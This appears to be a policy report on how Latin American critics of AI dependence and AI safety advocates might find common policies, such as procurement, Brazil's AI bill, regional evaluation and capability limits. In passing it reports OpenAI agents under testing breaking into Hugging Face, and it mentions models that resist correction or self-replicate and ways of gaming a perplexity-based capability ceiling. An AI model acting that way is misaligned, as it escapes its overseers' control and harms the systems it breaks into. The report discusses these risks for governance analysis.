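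The evidence comes mostly from marketing, so it is a better guide to how companies describe their products than to what buyers get. Some officials may understand the limits and want a local data centre anyway. Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies say they are bringing one in. They recommend measuring how much technology and skill a deal transfers and tracing what happens to the data.

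In late 2025 xAI announced a programme to bring Grok into El Salvador's public schools. Microsoft's support for Latam-GPT is a more complicated case. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that the model already runs on Azure, that Microsoft's credits last until February 2027, and that the agreement doesn't specify the licence terms on which outsiders may use or modify the model. The credits help a project with very little money, but they also leave about 60 institutions in 15 countries trying to reduce the region's dependence on foreign technology with a model that is built on one of Meta's and runs on Microsoft's computers.

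## Policies that could serve both aims

To satisfy both groups, a policy must make Latin America less dependent on foreign AI companies and lower the risk from racing, loss of control or a seizure of power. Latam-GPT does a little for the first aim and almost nothing for the second. A merger of American laboratories might slow the race, but it would leave Latin American governments with fewer suppliers. The policies that help with both aims are fairly routine ones about contracts, test results and incident reports.

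### Competition law and public purchasing

On 3 December 2026 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed PL 4675/25, the bill on large platforms that Lula sent to Congress in 2025. According to Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, the bill aims to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products. A new unit inside Cade, the competition authority, would investigate companies of "systemic relevance" and prepare special duties for them, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. Cade's tribunal would make the final decisions. The bill now goes to the Senate.

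Competition authorities usually act after a company has done harm, but Cade could impose these duties in advance. Correio do Povo's *Cade comemora aprovação do PL dos mercados digitais* reports that Cade welcomed the preventive tools.

One possible duty is interoperability, which means that different companies' systems can exchange and use data. For AI, it could let a ministry move its records, instructions and test results to another model without rebuilding the software around them. The left-wing party Psol tried to stop companies from charging for this, but the Chamber voted the change down. Such a charge would reduce the savings for the ministry that could cut its supplier's surcharge from $3 million to $1 million a year by making it $8 million cheaper to leave. If the supplier may charge $4 million for the connection, the surcharge can reach $2 million, which halves the savings.

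It is unclear how much of AI the bill would cover. The Chamber's summary mentions online shopping, logistics, payments, advertising, social networks and mobile operating systems, along with "other activities". Cloud services and AI models would presumably be covered only as "other activities".

Opponents see the bill as a threat from the state. *Câmara aprova projeto que amplia poder estatal sobre big techs* (Abrão, 2026) presents the vote as an expansion of state power. Deputies proposed limiting Cade to acting against companies it had already convicted, or giving Congress the final say on which companies to designate, but both amendments failed. The opponents' worry is reasonable, since a president could pressure a regulator to punish an uncooperative company, but giving Congress the decision would have encouraged companies to lobby it in every case.

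The bill does little for safety and could slightly harm it, because a laboratory whose customers can leave easily has one more reason to rush its next release. However, *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers, and a government can do that only if it can switch providers.

Contracts are a more flexible tool because a procurement office can often change them without a new law. To reduce dependence on a supplier, the office could ask for data in open formats and for warning before the supplier retires or alters a model. It could also ask for safety test results, prompt notice of serious incidents anywhere in the world, and, for police or military systems, an independent audit for hidden loyalties.

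Suppliers may raise prices or decline to bid, and a small agency may have no one who can interpret the test results. Trade law is less of an obstacle than it looks. Brazil withdrew in 2023 from talks to join the World Trade Organization's agreement on public purchasing, which left it free to set its own terms. Chile, Colombia and Peru have trade agreements that open much of their purchasing to American bidders, but a testing requirement that applies equally to every bidder should be compatible with those agreements. The United States could still respond to such a requirement by threatening a tariff.

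### Brazil's unfinished AI law

A contract protects only the buyer that signs it, whereas PL 2338/2023, Brazil's proposed general law on AI, would also cover private banks and hospitals. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after senators proposed almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024).

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies ever since. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counts 12 public hearings between May and September 2025. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reports that in June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate. At the time, it adds, the deputy in charge of the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that a month later Congress put the vote off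 until after the October elections. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached. The Chamber had still not voted on it when it passed the digital-markets bill in December.

The Senate's text sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people and their rights, bans a few uses and sets duties for the riskier systems. It also has rules for general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks, including some their developers did not plan. Developers must assess the risks of these systems before release, including any "systemic risk". A developer that finds a systemic risk must describe the model, document its tests, record the dangers it could not remove and publish a summary of the training data.

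The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk differently, tying it to the most advanced capabilities and presuming it above a compute threshold. The Brazilian text has no threshold and defines systemic risk by a system's effect on fundamental rights. A small regional model could therefore count as systemic in Brazil but not in the EU. A far more capable model might not count as systemic in Brazil if its developer saw no threat to anyone's rights.

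Article 42 would require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities: risks to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure, grave damage to property or the environment, and grave violations of rights. Fines go up to 50 million reais for each violation, about $9 million at the mid-2025 exchange rate. A frontier developer could easily pay that and would worry more about the power to suspend a system.

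In June 2026, the Brazilian researcher who surveyed AI safety work in the region wrote that its main AI laws and bills, in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, contained neither a compute threshold nor a provision on loss of control. This is true of the Senate's version of PL 2338. The bill requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but that oversight consists of an official being able to overrule a decision and does not address models that resist correction. It is harder to say whether the claim holds for every bill in the region, since 37 proposals are attached to this one alone. Ribeiro could still add a threshold, although the Senate would then have to consider the change.

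In *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, Levy Daniel (2025) judges Brazil's safety requirements much better developed than its neighbours'. The other bills include one from Costa Rica that ChatGPT wrote, and most of them mention audits or transparency but include no procedures for carrying them out.

Two exemptions in the Brazilian bill should bother safety advocates more than the missing threshold. The bill bans autonomous weapons but doesn't apply to systems used only for national defence, so it leaves out the military systems that someone planning a coup would most want. It also largely exempts research and testing before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested. If they had broken into a hospital in Recife, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report under this law.

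A companion bill from the government would create the national system of regulators to enforce the rules, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a business newspaper. The newspaper warns that a law meant to make business predictable could make it less so. Brasil de Fato names the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among those who resisted the bill in the Senate. Brazilian manufacturers buy AI and don't want to pay for the paperwork, so the dispute isn't simply between Brazil and American technology companies.

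### Test results and incident reports

Under PL 2338, developers would mostly evaluate their own models. Outside evaluators can check their work, but the value of the check depends on how much access the developer allows. With the least access, evaluators read the company's results. With more, they can test a model before release, including a version without its usual safeguards. With the most, they can study the trained parameters.

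Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos while Brazilian authorities were struggling to get permission to use it. Sovereignty critics and safety advocates could both reasonably ask for a Latin American body that sees the results of such tests and can run its own. Safeguards that work in English often weaken in other languages, and few evaluators in London or San Francisco know Guaraní well enough to test them in it.

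Companies would object that each new evaluator might leak a dangerous model or a trade secret. If each of n evaluators has an independent chance p of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each evaluator with full access to a model had an independent 2% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one evaluator, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. This is a good argument for having one regional body test models on behalf of twenty countries, rather than giving full access to twenty national evaluators. Member countries could see the findings without each holding the model.

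Incident reporting needs less trust. If AI agents break into a bank in Santiago, a bank in Lima should hear about it the same day. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a Costa Rican proposal for "minimum viable interoperability" between countries' AI rules by 2027. The proposal includes common terms, comparable risk categories, incident reports that other countries can use, and evaluation in several languages. Governments could agree on most of this without the United States or China, but they would need a law like PL 2338 or a clause in their contracts to get reports from the companies.

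A ministry that knows its supplier's failures still depends on that supplier, but it can choose a better one or decide a task is too sensitive to outsource. The safety benefit depends on whether evaluators can recognise a dangerous model. In November 2026, Britain's institute warned that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If a regional evaluator found no problems with a model, that would therefore be only modest reassurance.

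### A Latin American safety institute

Governments could employ the evaluators through an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises government on their risks. In June 2026, no Latin American government ran one or belonged to the international network of such institutes, of which Kenya was an early member.

The most developed proposal, from the Rio de Janeiro foreign-policy think tank CEBRI and technology institute ITS-Rio, is for Brazil to set up an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. It would give technical advice but not regulate. Because Brazil uses frontier models but doesn't build them, the institute would also look for ways to put AI to good use. The proposal has no budget or legal mandate. Separately, Brazil said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that it would create an institute focused on environmental applications. An institute that only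 monitored forests would address deforestation, a Brazilian priority, but would contribute nothing on loss of control.

An advisory institute would be easier to create than a regulator, and companies might be more open with it. But unless the institute had a legal right to information, companies could refuse to share it, and the institute could test only the models available to the public. Brazil's Congress could add that right and steady funding to PL 2338, since the Senate's version includes neither.

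Levy Daniel suggests regional institutes, because few countries could afford a good one alone. But politics could make a regional institute hard to sustain. Levy Daniel points out that Latin American governments often drop their predecessors' agreements, that existing agreements have no means of enforcement, and that Brazil favours regulation while Argentina has advertised its lack of regulation. The roadmap that ministers approved in Montevideo in 2024 did not deal with AI safety at all. It would probably be more realistic for Brazil to start an institute and let Chile, Uruguay or Costa Rica join when they want.

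Starting could be fairly cheap. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Brazilian staff could learn the methods in London and apply them in Portuguese. The risk for sovereignty is that Brazil would depend on Britain's judgement of American models, although reliance on foreign methods is easier to outgrow than reliance on foreign cloud services.

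### Shared public computers

Chatham House recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries pool computing equipment and expertise. One of its examples is Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners.

Pooling saves money because countries rarely all need their chips at once. If each of n countries uses m chips on average, its demand varies by a standard deviation of σ, and it keeps two standard deviations in reserve, separate clusters need

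n × (m + 2σ)

chips in total. If the variations are independent, a shared cluster needs only

n × m + 2σ√n.

For ten countries with m = 100 and σ = 40, the totals are 1,800 and about 1,250. The shared cluster is 30% smaller.

Sharing machines between countries also creates a new dependence. If the machines are in Brazil, a Brazilian president could cut off Argentina during a dispute, so partners would want a treaty or a second site. The chips would still be subject to American export controls.

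Safety advocates have little reason to fear a regional cluster of 5,000 advanced chips. Anton Leicht estimated that a serious frontier project would need about three million, or 600 times as many. The cluster could even help safety advocates if universities had reserved time on it to run safety tests. It also matters who allocates computing time, because a scientific council is less likely than a president's office to let the security services use the cluster to search everyone's messages.

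### A ceiling on capability

None of these policies would make the leading companies slow down, but a proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made on 30 November 2026 might. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

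An enforced limit would remove the reward for being first to exceed it, and developers could spend the time on precautions. The difficulty is deciding where to set the limit.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

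exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity. Models split text differently, so a fair comparison has to adjust for this and use a passage that no model has seen in training.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to cooperate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The objection seems right, because such training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting newspaper articles.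 A developer could also flatten the probabilities its model reports, which would raise its perplexity without changing its best answer.

A ceiling that worked could give Latin American buyers more choice. If the leading companies had to wait a year at the ceiling, the best open-weight models would probably catch up, and a ministry could choose among several nearly equal models. But regulators might decide that open-weight models can never have adequate safeguards and set a lower ceiling for them, which would give the closed companies a lead protected by law. Sovereignty critics would therefore care more about how the agreement treats open-weight models than about the rest of it.

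A limit that applied only to released models would also not cover a company that keeps its strongest system for itself, which is the power concentration risk that safety advocates worry about most.

Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" is broader and vaguer. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. In November, Burnham set out four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check them; and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20, the group of large economies, to agree to this while Britain chairs it in 2027.

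The Compact does not yet set a ceiling. Three of its guardrails directly address loss of control, but none covers who owns AI or which countries can use it. Britain also has no law of its own to offer as a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international deal before it introduces one, despite pressure from Parliament.

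Argentina, Brazil and Mexico are G20 members, and the group works by consensus, so each could withhold agreement until changes are made. One obvious change would be to let independent experts from countries without frontier developers take part in the checks. But the United States could also block agreement, and Senado Notícias notes that Trump and Xi Jinping set aside AI regulation when they met in late September.

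### When a slowdown is a cartel

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree to wait six months before training models stronger than their current ones. If they are right about the danger, everyone is safer, but they have also agreed to keep a better product off the market, which is the kind of deal competition law exists to stop.

Chatbot subscribers in the United States have already filed a suit alleging that AI companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), which dates the suit to 18 September 2026. Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal. American law generally lets competitors jointly ask the government for regulation, but a private agreement to slow development would be much harder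 to defend.

Good intentions might not protect an agreement between competitors in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court replied that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful has to persuade Congress. Courts have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting it, but the case shows how an agreement that sounds responsible could hide a refusal to improve.

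Latin American authorities could also have a say. Brazil's competition law applies to conduct abroad that has effects in Brazil, and it lists agreements to limit production among the possible offences. Cade, the country's competition authority, could therefore in theory investigate a pause agreed between AI companies, even one that safety advocates had long asked for. Such a pause could plausibly harm a Brazilian hospital waiting for a better diagnostic tool.

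Public supervision would first change the legal position of companies that work together on safety. The US Defense Production Act already lets companies cooperate under government-sponsored agreements and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks before the subscribers sued, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

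Supervision should also change the terms of the companies' agreement. An official, not the companies, would set the limit and its end date. The companies could share evidence of danger, but not information about prices, customers or launch plans for ordinary products, and any newcomer that met the same safety standard could proceed. Outside evaluators would check compliance, and the government would publish its reasons. If the prices of existing models rose sharply during a pause on new ones, the increase should be investigated.

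This would deal with the cartel but could create a different danger. In Rose Hadshar's fictional scenario, the leading company comes to steer the secret council that runs American AI development. A supervised slowdown would bring the same parties together. Courts, Congress and a free press would help hold them accountable. Observers from foreign competition authorities would help too, since people in São Paulo would bear some of the burden of a slowdown but have no vote on who supervises it.

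### What the United Nations can do

Lula would prefer the United Nations to be the supervisor. The General Assembly has created two bodies, both limited to civilian uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, much as climate scientists do for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and others, and held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

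According to Chatham House, the panel's preliminary report found no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, most voluntary and run by companies. The Geneva meeting then proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing efforts and help them agree on common methods. It would not create a global regulator, and Chatham House says the dialogue can't impose anything on the United States or China.

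The UN currently offers much less than Lula asks for. It gives countries without their own experts an assessment of AI that no company paid for, and it gives small states a chance to shape standards that suppliers may later adopt, but it does not make laboratories in California delay their work. The panel might matter more for safety if governments came to trust it to say when a capability limit was close, because two rival powers are unlikely to accept each other's word.

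The ratings in the table are inferences from how each policy works.

| Policy | Less dependence? | Less risk from racing, loss of control or seizure of power? | Who could enact it? | Who objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law and interoperability | Yes, if it covers AI and cloud services | Little; may speed up racing | National legislatures and competition authorities | Large platforms, critics of state power |
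| Conditions on public purchasing | Yes | Somewhat, especially for police and military systems | Ministries, often without a new law | Suppliers, perhaps the US government |
| Outside evaluation and incident reporting, with regional access | Somewhat | Yes, if someone acts on the results | Governments for reports; companies must grant access or a law must require it | Companies worried about secrets and leaks |
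| Regional safety institute | Somewhat, through local expertise | Somewhat | Brazil alone, or several governments | Governments that oppose regulation |
| Shared public compute | Yes for research, but not for chips | Little | Groups of governments | Taxpayers, partners who distrust the host |
| Agreed capability limits | Uncertain; depends on the rules for open models | Yes, if anyone can measure and enforce them | Leading companies under the US and Chinese governments | Antitrust plaintiffs, companies that expect to win |
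| Manchester Compact | Little as drafted | Somewhat, if governments make it binding | The G20, by consensus | Governments that oppose regulation |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Somewhat, through independent advice | Little for now | The General Assembly | The United States |

Purchasing conditions and outside evaluation do best on both tests. They also support each other, because a contract can require the results that evaluators need. Capability limits could do far more for safety than either, but Latin American governments can't enact them.

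### What the region can bargain with

Minerals are probably the weakest form of leverage, though the most tempting. At a commonly cited 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, the 500-megawatt data centre that OpenAI and Sur Energy want in Patagonia would need about 13,500 tonnes, which Chile mines in about a day. At an assumed $10,000 a tonne, that copper would cost $135 million, or about half a per cent of the project's $25 billion. A ban on copper exports would barely affect OpenAI, but it would hurt Chile's treasury and the builders and carmakers that need copper. Lithium goes mainly into batteries, and Chile sells most of its lithium to China, so restricting it would be an awkward way to put pressure on AI companies in California.

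Energy gives a government more leverage, because a company has to ask for a site and a grid connection. Brazil may soon handle these requests separately from its AI rules. Sobreira (2026) reports in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that Ribeiro wants Congress to prioritise incentives for data centres in a separate bill from PL 2338. There may be good reasons for this, since a shorter bill is easier to pass, but if Congress grants the tax breaks first, it gives up its best chance to ask for test results or access to restricted models in exchange.

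The region's users are also valuable to AI companies, since they make 14% of the world's visits to AI services. Threatening a ban is unattractive, because Brazilians would lose ChatGPT at once while OpenAI would lose only some of its customers, many of whom pay nothing. A rule that lets companies stay if they report incidents is more credible than a ban, and the 2024 dispute with X showed that Brazil will enforce its rules against a large American company.

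Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, a useful bloc when the region votes together. It doesn't always do so. When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The Assembly's resolutions don't bind companies, so the region's votes are most useful for getting its experts and languages into the common standards.

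Governments have the most control over what they buy. Brazil's public bodies have negotiated much of their spending on foreign software and cloud services agency by agency. Brazil, Chile and Uruguay could put the same clause in their next contracts, requiring each AI supplier to give a regional evaluator the safety results it gives Britain's institute. The supplier would already have written the report, so cost would be a weak objection. It might object to sharing confidential results, and whether it agreed would then depend on how much the three governments' business is worth to it.

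## Attempts at alliance and the part distrust has played

Latin American governments would probably find it easier to put safety tests into their contracts if sovereignty critics and AI safety advocates asked for them together. So far the two groups have mostly met on the sidelines of events organized by others. The best example is the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and the first held in a developing country.

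### Two meetings at the same hour

On 20 February, research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists ITS-Rio, one of the two Brazilian organisations that proposed a national AI safety institute, among the five founding partners. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, announced that the network will test AI in many languages, classify the harms AI does to women, write guidance for public purchasing, improve evaluation methods and check AI tools that give health information. ITS-Rio will work on evaluation methods, using AI's effect on jobs as the test case.

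The speakers mostly used "safety" to mean preventing harm from systems already in use. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation pointed out that in some African languages the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. Both sovereignty critics and safety researchers would want that fixed. But none of the five projects deals with loss of control or with who owns the models. Microsoft's head of responsible AI spoke at the launch and offered support, which some of the company's critics would find hard to accept.

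At the same hour, AI Safety Connect, a group that brings officials and safety researchers together twice a year, held a session on what middle powers can do about frontier AI. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) has the transcript. The panel included the head of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, a World Bank vice-president and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic and co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

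Tallinn said he worried much less about how people use AI than about the leading laboratories, which he said were in a "cutthroat race" to build superintelligence. He thought the United States was reluctant to interfere because it relies on AI for its economic power, and that other countries didn't understand the danger. But he thought those countries had more people and more economic power than the AI leaders, so enough pressure from them could solve the problem. He said a $10 billion project, already very hard to carry out, would be impossible if it were illegal.

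Tallinn's argument is close to a sovereignty argument, since it asks the rest of the world to pressure a few American companies. Its weak point is how that pressure would become law. Brazil can only set conditions for selling in Brazil, not outlaw a training run in California, and Tallinn offered no plan for getting dozens of importing countries to set the same conditions.

Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, made a more modest claim, that small states don't always set the rules for technology built elsewhere but can help work out which precautions are effective. She compared this to airports, which need research and simulations to decide how long a plane should wait before taking off behind an Airbus A380. If every country chose a different gap, airlines would struggle. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, spoke about AI safety in ASEAN, which set up a regional network on the subject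 in 2025, and warned that rules achieve little without an agency to enforce them. Latin America has no such network, and nobody from the region was on the panel. None of the nine listed speakers at the other launch was Latin American either, despite ITS-Rio's role.

The scheduling clash was probably an accident at a summit with 600,000 recorded participants. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, another founding partner, saw a more lasting problem in several AI safety networks starting at once, and asked them to coordinate instead of competing.

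In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) are more hopeful about such side events. As the official summits narrow, they write, gatherings such as AI Safety Connect have become more formal spaces for people working on AI ethics and safety. Okolo also co-wrote the paper describing dependence on imported AI as a form of technological colonialism, so at least one severe critic of dependence seems willing to treat safety advocates as fellow outsiders.

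### The declaration Brazil signed reluctantly

Governments adopted the New Delhi Declaration at the end of the summit. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, China and Brazil among the declaration's supporters. The summary in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government site Vikaspedia, describes voluntary platforms for sharing tools and research. The governments also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security.

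Brazil had gone to New Delhi to argue for the United Nations. Tech Policy Press points out that the Declaration does not explicitly mention the UN or multilateralism, in which states make the decisions. The Declaration favours "multistakeholder" cooperation, which gives companies and other groups a role alongside governments. James Görgen writes in CircleID that Lula disliked the omission and that Brazil endorsed the text only at the last minute.

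Görgen thinks multistakeholder bodies end up serving whoever has the most money. He argues that companies gained control of ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, while civil society was left with a token role. The UN, however, gives votes to governments, including those that spy on their citizens. Campaigners from both groups might do better in a multistakeholder body if it actually let them in.

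The New Delhi summit mostly did not include civil society. *Global AI Governance*, by the digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, reports that the Global South Alliance, a coalition of similar groups, wrote beforehand to ask for a formal role and did not get one. Alanoca and Okolo write that the summit excluded civil society from the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended.

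The same governments and companies that disappointed sovereignty critics also disappointed safety advocates. Brazil and Japan had co-chaired a working group on security, but according to Data Privacy Brasil the Declaration did not acknowledge its results. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concludes that the summit shifted the agenda from safety to adoption. It adds that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

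The two groups don't seem to have recognized a common cause. Brookings saw the summit as abandoning safety, but Data Privacy Brasil, a leading Brazilian critic, complained that the discussions had continued to put "innovation and future risks" ahead of the Global South's structural needs. Critics who believe the future-risks agenda has just won have little reason to offer its supporters an alliance.

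### Red lines and superintelligence

Two public statements from 2025 did more to put the groups' names side by side. In September, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* around the UN General Assembly. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". With less than four weeks left in 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement.

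The organisers don't insist on particular prohibitions, but they suggest banning the use of AI for mass surveillance or to control the launch of nuclear weapons. They also suggest banning AI systems that copy themselves without authorisation or that people can't shut down.

The call has more than 300 prominent supporters, including two former Latin American presidents, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru, and a former Argentine minister, Gustavo Béliz. Three Latin American organisations also signed: C Minds, which works on technology policy in Mexico; Fundación Gabo, Gabriel García Márquez's journalism foundation in Colombia; and LAPIN, an internet policy research group in Brasília. LAPIN is the closest of these to the sovereignty critics, because it works on data protection and surveillance. Aneja's Digital Futures Lab signed too, so the organisation behind the new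 Global South network already had a link to safety campaigners.

Some of the other signatories suggest that safety advocates and critics of corporate power can work together. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Yanis Varoufakis signed, as did Kate Crawford, who has written about the labour and minerals behind AI. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work.

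The list also includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese company Z.ai. One suggested prohibition covers the uncontrolled release of AI that can attack critical infrastructure. Z.ai has since published the open-weight model that scores highest on hacking, so it would be useful to know which releases the company thinks the prohibition would cover.

None of the suggested red lines limits who may own AI or how dependent a country may become. A company could respect them all even if every ministry in Peru depended on its systems. The ban on mass surveillance comes closest to the critics' concerns, since it would apply to imported police systems. Diplomats or officials from Brazil have joined the campaign's workshops, but the organisers held these in New York, London, Singapore, New Delhi and Paris, and none in Latin America.

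In the discussion under *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, a reader was disappointed that the call did not mention human extinction. One of the organisers replied that they had deliberately left it out because mentioning it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which they see as a step towards most of the worst outcomes.

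The second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025, is shorter and much more demanding. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It had 134,015 signatures by a later count. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the leading signatories, who range from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. None of those named is Latin American, though the full list is so long that it almost certainly includes many Latin Americans.

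The phrase "public buy-in" does not specify which public must agree. The poll that accompanied the statement covered only the United States, where 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. If only Americans' agreement is required, they could approve a technology that would transform Brazil without anyone asking Brazilians. Sovereignty critics could reasonably ask for one more condition, that people outside the countries developing superintelligence must also consent. Safety advocates would give up nothing by accepting this condition if they believe, as they say, that the danger is global.

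### Could the Catholic Church act as a broker?

The Vatican took up both groups' worries in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI from January 2025, and Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical to AI. In the note, the Vatican objects to a few powerful companies controlling the main uses of AI, because they could manipulate people for profit. It also takes seriously researchers' warnings that autonomous weapons could lead to technology that threatens humanity's survival. These concerns appear in different parts of the note, and the Vatican does not present them as one problem.

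Leo also has an unusual background for a mediator. He was born in Chicago, spent many years in Peru and became a Peruvian citizen. About four in ten Catholics live in Latin America. The Vatican has settled disputes in the region before, including one over islands in the Beagle Channel that brought Argentina and Chile close to war in 1978.

In that dispute, however, two governments had asked for help and could sign a treaty. Neither sovereignty critics nor safety advocates have a leader who can make an agreement on their behalf. Feminist groups are prominent in Latin American digital-rights work, and many have fought the bishops over abortion, so they might not welcome the Church as a host.

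The Church's direct links to safety campaigns are also slight. Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI, signed the superintelligence statement. The Red Lines organisers count Pope Francis among leaders who have supported binding international limits since the campaign's launch, but he died five months before it. He had called for a binding treaty on AI in 2023. The Church could usefully invite both groups to the same meeting, but nothing suggests it has done so in Latin America.

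### What the critics hold against safety advocates

Distrust means rejecting a proposal because of who makes it or what they seem to want. People who trust each other completely can still disagree about the proposal itself. Much of what sovereignty critics say about AI safety mixes distrust of its advocates with disagreement about their proposals.

Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Summit*, written during the New Delhi meeting, relays three concerns of Global South advocacy groups. The groups think the meeting's organisers treated AI harms as technical accidents instead of results of how society works, promised inclusion without explaining who would gain from data centres, and let a "technocratic focus on AI Safety Institutes" displace talk about rights. The third is a direct objection to one of the safety advocates' favourite institutions, but it is mostly a disagreement about priorities, as the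 groups don't accuse anyone of hiding a motive.

Money is a more likely source of distrust. The Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in the region in June 2026 estimated that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given the region about $800,000 in a handful of grants. Most other support came from organisations tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The researcher thinks this makes local institutions reasonably wary of looking like branches of someone else's project. National science agencies fund plenty of AI research but have no identifiable AI safety programme.

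Critics can't be objecting to AI safety funding only because it is foreign. Even Latam-GPT has accepted support from Amazon Web Services and, later, Microsoft, and many of the region's digital-rights groups depend on American and European foundations. If critics accept those grants but not AI safety grants, they presumably object to the donor's priorities or associates.

Those friends include people at the leading laboratories. Tallinn warned the New Delhi audience about companies in which he had invested. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, signed the Red Lines call, which lists him as an adviser to xAI. A Latin American official whose government can't get Anthropic's Mythos might well wonder whose interests such people serve. But Tallinn also wants to slow those companies down, and his investments presumably help him understand them. PauseAI, a protest group, campaigns openly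 for the laboratories to stop.

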